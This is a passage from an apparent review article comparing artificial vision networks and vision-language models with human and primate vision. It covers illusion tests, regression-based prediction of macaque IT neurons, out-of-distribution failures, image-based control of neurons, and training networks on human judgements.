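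### Drawing a ruler on the picture

Image tools do not always correct a model's errors, which suggests that the difficulty is not only in seeing small differences. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested a system, built mainly on Gemini 3 Flash, that could draw lines on a picture, crop it and place the crops side by side. One task used altered figures of the Hering illusion, in which straight lines normally look bowed. The model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but it often reported that the line in the picture was straight even when that line clearly curved away from the reference.

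Wang and Wang suspect that nearly all the illusion pictures in training data are genuine, so models learn that anything resembling the Hering figure contains straight lines. Their observation fits well with the model recalling the illusion, but they don't report how often it happened. In a separate task, the model could sample colours and described a difference of one brightness step in 255 as "effectively the same". That is a reasonable answer to a question about appearance, since a person would hardly notice the difference.

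A different use of image processing worked much better. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 on a competition test based on VI-Probe. For the Ebbinghaus figure, their program removed the surrounding circles and laid one central circle over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they left the picture unchanged but told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. Because the model had help designed for each illusion, its score can't be compared directly with those of 2025 models that had no such help.

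The latest models also have trouble with less famous illusions. Zhao and colleagues asked models more than 3,000 questions about 650 photographs of real scenes that people misread at first glance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 61.4 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 per cent. Models are less likely to have memorised answers about these photographs than about the Müller-Lyer figure, so recall of a famous figure is unlikely to explain all the errors.

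### What a verbal answer can reveal about vision

A model can answer questions about visual illusions correctly without seeing them. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a model with its vision switched off answered 88 per cent of questions about motion illusions correctly, evidently because the wording of the questions and the options gave away most of the answers.

A model can also give a wrong answer after processing an image accurately. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-32B could report which of several dots a line pointed to. Its answers were off by 4 to 6 dots on average, but a linear readout trained on the features from its visual encoder was off by only 0.7 dots. The angle of the line was almost as easy to recover from the features that reached the language model as from the encoder's, so the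 bias probably arose in the language model itself. The readout shows only that the information is present, and the language model may be unable to use it.

Wrong answers about illusions are therefore weak evidence that a model's vision is poor or alien. A right answer is much more informative when memory would have produced a wrong one. On the altered Müller-Lyer figures, Qwen3-VL-235B was right 99 per cent of the time, which it could not have done by recalling that the lines are equal. Without the arrowheads, it was right only 32 per cent of the time, so it seems to have used the arrowheads to judge length. On the altered Ebbinghaus figures, the same model got none right.

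## Predicting the activity of visual cortex

Researchers can also compare a network with a brain by recording from neurons, without relying on either system's reports. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects, without using neural data in its training, could predict how neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream, would respond to new images. Two systems that worked in unrelated ways would be unlikely to match like this, so the result became the main evidence against the view that networks see in an alien way.

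### Fitting a network's features to a neuron

The experimenters flash images at a monkey and count the electrical spikes at each electrode. They run the same images through a network and record the activity of every unit in one layer. Then they look for a weighted sum of the units that matches the neuron:

r̂(x) = b + Σ_i w_i · f_i(x)

Here r̂(x) is the predicted firing rate for image x, f_i(x) the activity of unit i, w_i its weight and b a constant. A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, so countless sets of weights would reproduce the recorded responses exactly, and most of them would be useless for a new image. Ridge regression therefore chooses the weights that minimise

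Σ_x [r(x) − r̂(x)]² + λ · Σ_i w_i²

The first term is the error on the recorded responses r(x). The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experimenters then freeze the weights and predict the responses to images they had set aside.

A neuron doesn't respond to the same image in exactly the same way twice, so no model can predict it perfectly. To estimate how much is predictable, researchers split the repeated presentations of each image into two halves and correlate the neuron's average responses in one half with those in the other. They then correct for having used only half the data at a time. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, follow the usual convention for scoring a neuron:

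score = r_pred² / r_cons²

Here r_pred is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the held-out images, and r_cons is the neuron's corrected correlation with itself. If r_pred is 0.6 and r_cons is 0.8, the score is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56.

The 2014 network accounted for just under half of the predictable variation in IT. Yamins and colleagues had tried many networks, and those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The order of the layers also matched the order of areas in the brain, where V4 comes before IT. In a network examined in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the first half of the layers predicted V4 better than the later layers did, and the later layers predicted IT better.

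Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks that opened in 2018, uses a related regression method, which first compresses the units into a smaller number of combinations. It reports the score of each network's best layer. At first, the ranking seemed to confirm the link between recognising objects and resembling the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brain-Score's founders found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their ability to predict IT, although the link was already weaker among the best classifiers.

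### Why capable systems might converge

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, explain such results with what they call the contravariance principle, the principle that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many rules can separate a red ball from a blue cube on a white table, but far fewer can recognise thousands of kinds of object at any distance, from any side and in any light. Evolution and training work very differently, but if only a few solutions exist, both may end up with similar ones.

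Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) extend the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Each extra task a network performs rules out some of the solutions that worked for the others. A larger network is more likely to be capable of representing a solution that remains, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They therefore expect capable networks to converge on a shared statistical model of the world the images come from.

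To test this, Huh and colleagues took each picture in a set, found the other pictures that a network represented most similarly, and counted how many of these neighbours two networks had in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. The overlap between vision networks and language models also grew as the language models became more capable, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

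The argument depends on the task being hard for every method, and ImageNet may not be hard enough. A BagNet can correctly classify more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs using small patches alone, so a network could succeed with methods that people don't use. The argument also requires the network and the brain to have much the same task. A monkey uses its eyes to climb, grasp food and recognise its companions, whereas a network trained on ImageNet learns to classify photographs into categories that include 118 breeds of dog.

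### Other explanations for a good fit

Networks and brains might match because they have learned from similar pictures. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with scans of human brain activity and found that convolutional networks and vision transformers predicted the activity about equally well, as did networks trained for different tasks. The choice of training images made the largest difference. This is compatible with the idea that networks and brains converge because they learn from the same world, but it makes the difficulty of the task a less likely cause. Networks trained on the same photographs, such as those in ImageNet, can also resemble one another merely because they have learned the same shortcuts.

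The regression is a more serious problem, because it can produce a high score even when the network and the neuron respond to different things. Suppose a neuron responds only to how round an object is. A network has no unit for roundness but has one for smooth shading, and in photographs the two have a correlation of 0.9. A regression that puts all its weight on shading will explain 81 per cent of the neuron's variation. It will do as well on held-out photographs, since the two are correlated there too.

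Networks with very different designs and training goals reach similar scores at predicting visual cortex activity. Prince (2025), in *Parametric control along encoding axes IT*, argues that a method as flexible as ridge regression can produce a high score from features that don't match the brain's.

Regression also tests only how well the network predicts the neurons. A network could score perfectly if it had every feature that IT neurons need, even if it also had thousands that IT lacks. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) therefore also measures reverse predictivity, or how well neurons predict the network's units. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that networks predicted neurons in macaque IT considerably better than those neurons predicted the networks. This suggests that the networks respond to many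 things that the recorded neurons don't, though a few hundred electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers et al., 2023) rejects prediction scores as the main test of such models. Most benchmarks use images in which shape, texture, colour and background vary together, so a model can predict the responses without anyone learning which property matters. Psychologists usually change one property at a time to test a hypothesis, and Bowers and colleagues argue that networks fail to reproduce many of the findings from these experiments.

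In replies published alongside their article, Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of today's networks doesn't refute the approach. DiCarlo and colleagues wanted to add the psychologists' experiments to shared benchmarks, so that every model is tested on them. Neither group disputes that a network can predict well for the wrong reason. But the benchmark proposal has a practical advantage, because a model that takes in any image yields a prediction for any experiment, whereas many psychological theories cover only the few experiments they were written to explain.

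Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish a statistical model, which only has to produce the right output for a given input, from a mechanistic one, which is meant to identify the causes that link the two. They think networks should for now count at best as statistical models of vision, because their decisions remain largely opaque. But they admit that object recognition may have no simple explanation. If so, a model wouldn't be wrong just because nobody can summarise it.

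### Predictions on unfamiliar images

If a regression has found the features that drive a neuron, it should still predict the neuron's activity when the images change. Madan and colleagues tested this with recordings from seven monkeys over 109 sessions. The monkeys saw 8,233 photographs in more than 300,000 presentations of 83 milliseconds each. Most of the electrodes were in IT, and a few were in V2 and V4.

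For an ordinary test, they held out a random quarter of the images in each session. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they held out the quarter with the highest values of one property, such as colour saturation, and fitted the regression to the rest. They repeated this for hue, brightness, contrast and colour temperature, and with the lowest quarter instead of the highest. They divided the OOD score by the ordinary one, so a ratio of 1 would mean the regression did as well on the OOD test as on the ordinary test.

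The ratio was well below 1 for all eight networks and all five properties. CLIP did best, keeping 66 per cent of its score on the images with the highest colour temperature. A standard vision transformer did worst, keeping 20 per cent on the most saturated images. Another network kept 33 per cent on images with high hue values. Because these figures come from different networks, they don't show which kind of change does the most damage. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* gives the worst case rather than a typical one when it describes the models as performing "only about 20 percent as well" on unfamiliar data.

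The ratios are also based on squared correlations, which makes the fall look steeper. A ratio of 0.20 means the correlation itself fell to about 45 per cent of its usual value, and a ratio of 0.66 means it fell to about 81 per cent. Those are still large losses for a change as mild as stronger colours. In the same article, Madan compares such a model to a version of Newton's laws that works for planets but not for objects falling off a desk.

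The failures more likely came from the weights of the regression than from the networks' processing of the pictures. All the photographs looked natural, and Madan and colleagues note that they may well have resembled the networks' training images. In the example of roundness and shading, the prediction would fail on line drawings, where a ball has no shading, even if the network processed the drawings perfectly.

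Madan and colleagues found support for this by measuring how far the test images were from the images used to fit the regression. For each test image, they found the fitted image with the most similar network features, then averaged the distances. Predictions were worse when the test images were further away (rank correlation −0.45 across all the splits by colour, brightness and contrast). Their main results don't include how well one monkey's neurons would predict another's under the same changes, which would be a useful baseline. If those predictions also became much less accurate, the loss would reflect the regression more than the networks.

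Training networks on neural data may help them predict visual cortex activity. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network trained on the brain activity of mice watching natural videos. After the researchers fitted it to three new mice using natural videos, it could predict how about 30,000 neurons responded to moving noise and flashing dots, kinds of images it had not trained on. But mouse vision is much simpler than a macaque's. The network also learned directly from neurons, so its success is not evidence that learning to recognise objects makes a network resemble a brain.

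In a conference abstract, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks that resemble the brain also cope better with unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. They compared 70 ImageNet-trained networks with scans of human visual cortex. For each network they calculated effective robustness, or how much better it does on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

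Networks that were more robust to changes in texture resembled the early visual areas V1 and V2 more closely. For the later areas, V4 and IT, this was true only when people in the scanner had looked at synthetic images rather than natural ones. A benchmark based on natural photographs may therefore fail to identify the networks whose later layers generalise as people do. This is a problem for most of the evidence above, which comes from photographs or realistic pictures of objects.

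### Whether better classifiers are worse models of the brain

If hard tasks force systems to converge, networks should predict the brain better as they get better at recognising objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks improved as models of IT on Brain-Score until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the neural variation. Among more accurate networks, the best scores for predicting IT fell.

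People submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, so nobody can be sure how the networks were made. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the test on several hundred networks from a public library. Of these, 111 matched people on ImageNet and four surpassed them. The same reversal appeared. EVA-02, a superhuman classifier from 2023, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

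The earlier study, from 2023, compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. It gives a similar example, in which a network with 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as one with 74.3 per cent. In both examples, the better classifier was neither a better nor a worse model of the brain. The recordings were also narrow in scope. Each monkey saw only 14 images, though at many different positions, and the electrodes were in regions that respond to faces.

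Results from other studies differ on what happens as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. With more computation, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to people's, but their match to neurons levelled off. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision transformer that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and found that size still helped. The largest versions, trained on the pictures most like what people see, came closest to recordings of human brain activity.

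The controlled studies are better evidence about the effect of size than comparisons of ready-made networks, which differ in many ways at once. They don't support a general decline in how well networks predict brain activity. But their measurements differ, since a scan averages over huge numbers of neurons and an electrode picks up only a few. For individual sites in IT, the safest conclusion is that better object recognition no longer guarantees better predictions.

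Large networks fare better when tested on behaviour. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), 91 people learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each pictured object as a gift, and another 82 learned which of two pictures would earn more points. The researchers trained a simple learner on the features of each of 86 networks and checked how well it predicted people's choices. Vision networks tended to predict the choices better if they were larger (rank correlation 0.48) or trained on more images (0.52), and versions of CLIP did best in both tasks. These tasks depend on broad properties, such as whether an object is metal or edible, so a network could predict the choices well even if it recognised objects by different features from those people use.

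A large network may not be necessary. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, Cowley and colleagues built an accurate model of V4 neurons by alternating between recording and training, then looked for much smaller models that would also predict the responses. Their work challenges the need for millions of weights to explain V4. But V4 comes before IT, and its features are probably simpler.

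Huh and colleagues report that as networks become more capable, they agree more with one another. If their predictions of neural activity have nonetheless levelled off, networks may be converging on a solution that the brain only partly shares. Linsley and colleagues suspect something similar. They find that the most accurate classifiers increasingly use backgrounds and even watermarks, which people consider unimportant for recognising the object.

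### Steering neurons with images

A stricter test is to use a network to design an image that will change a neuron's activity in a chosen way. In the earlier example, the neuron responds to roundness but the network detects shading. A program can raise the predicted response by adding smooth shading to a cube, but the neuron doesn't respond. This reveals a mismatch that didn't show up in tests on held-out photographs.

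*Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be as Robust as Corresponding Biological Neural Representations* (Guo et al., 2022) used this approach to search for small changes to images that would strongly alter the activity of neurons in macaque IT. It found that the neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. People's stable perception had suggested that their neurons must be stable too, so this result narrows the apparent gap between brains and networks. Perception may be stable because the brain combines many neurons whose errors differ, but the experiment doesn't test that.

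In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of some neurons without affecting their neighbours. On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites in a monkey's IT cortex responded to natural images. Overnight, they fitted a network to those sites and used it to design subtle changes to new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the photographs with and without the changes.

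In one experiment, Gaziv and colleagues tried to raise the activity of one site out of seven. That site normally produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, depending on the photograph. Photographs with changes almost invisible to people raised its rate to an average of 514, while the other sites hardly responded. In tests on three monkeys with more complicated targets, the intended effect of a single image was about two and a half times as large as its side effects. The researchers also produced a series of activity patterns across the neurons that spelled "MIT" when plotted side by side.

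The network correctly predicted which patterns would be easy or hard to produce, but it generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. It also predicted that no single change would work on every photograph, so the program had to design a new one for each. A network that had learned only a few correlates of each neuron's activity would be unlikely to succeed at this, so the result is much stronger evidence of shared features than a high prediction score is.

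Adversarial training seems to make a network much better at producing images that control neurons' activity. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained (robust) one. The two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The study then used each network to make series of images that should raise a neuron's activity by set amounts. The robust network's images reliably changed the neurons' firing in the intended steps, while the standard network's images controlled it far less well. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that a robust vision transformer also succeeded, and that images made with robust networks looked more like shapes, while those from other networks looked more like textures.

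Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) then systematically compared networks in *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises three of their findings. Networks that predicted neurons' activity well could not always control it. Those that failed to control it tended to add very fine patterns to images, and these patterns had less effect on neurons. Some networks that couldn't design effective images could still predict which of the other networks' images would work.

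The last finding suggests that the failing networks contain features like the brain's, but also others that a search exploits first. Ordinary adversarial examples may work the same way. The finding also explains why Linsley and colleagues found that adversarial training made no difference to predictions of IT. Natural photographs rarely contain the patterns to which robust and standard networks respond differently. But control over some neurons doesn't mean that the whole system matches, and robust networks still place the boundaries between categories differently from people.

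### Training networks to be more like people

Researchers can also build human judgements into training. Linsley and colleagues used a game called ClickMe, in which people mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. People marked about 200,000 of the ImageNet training photographs. The researchers' method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual loss when the pixels that most affect the network's answer differ from the ones people marked.

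In the 2023 study, six networks trained this way predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did, in all three sets of recordings. The six used various existing designs, so the design of ordinary networks can't be the main obstacle to a better match, and what they learn from seems to matter more.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) aimed to teach networks how categories relate, using people's judgements of similarity. An ordinary classifier learns to tell a dog from a cat and a dog from a lorry, but its labels don't indicate that the dog is more like the cat. The judgements came from people who saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large network until its choices resembled people's, had it judge many more sets of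 three, and trained other networks to reproduce its judgements.

The retrained networks agreed better with people about similarity, and they also became more accurate on several tests of out-of-distribution images, including photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers. Resemblance to people and accuracy on unfamiliar images improved together here, though they often don't. The resemblance came from the human judgements used in retraining, so this isn't evidence that networks become more like people on their own.

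The benefit may also be limited to the kind of judgement used in training. Demircan and colleagues tested three sets of networks that researchers had made more human-like, including harmonised ones and some trained with an earlier method of Muttenthaler's. Two of the methods made the networks more accurate at the learning tasks on average, but none consistently made them better at predicting people's choices.
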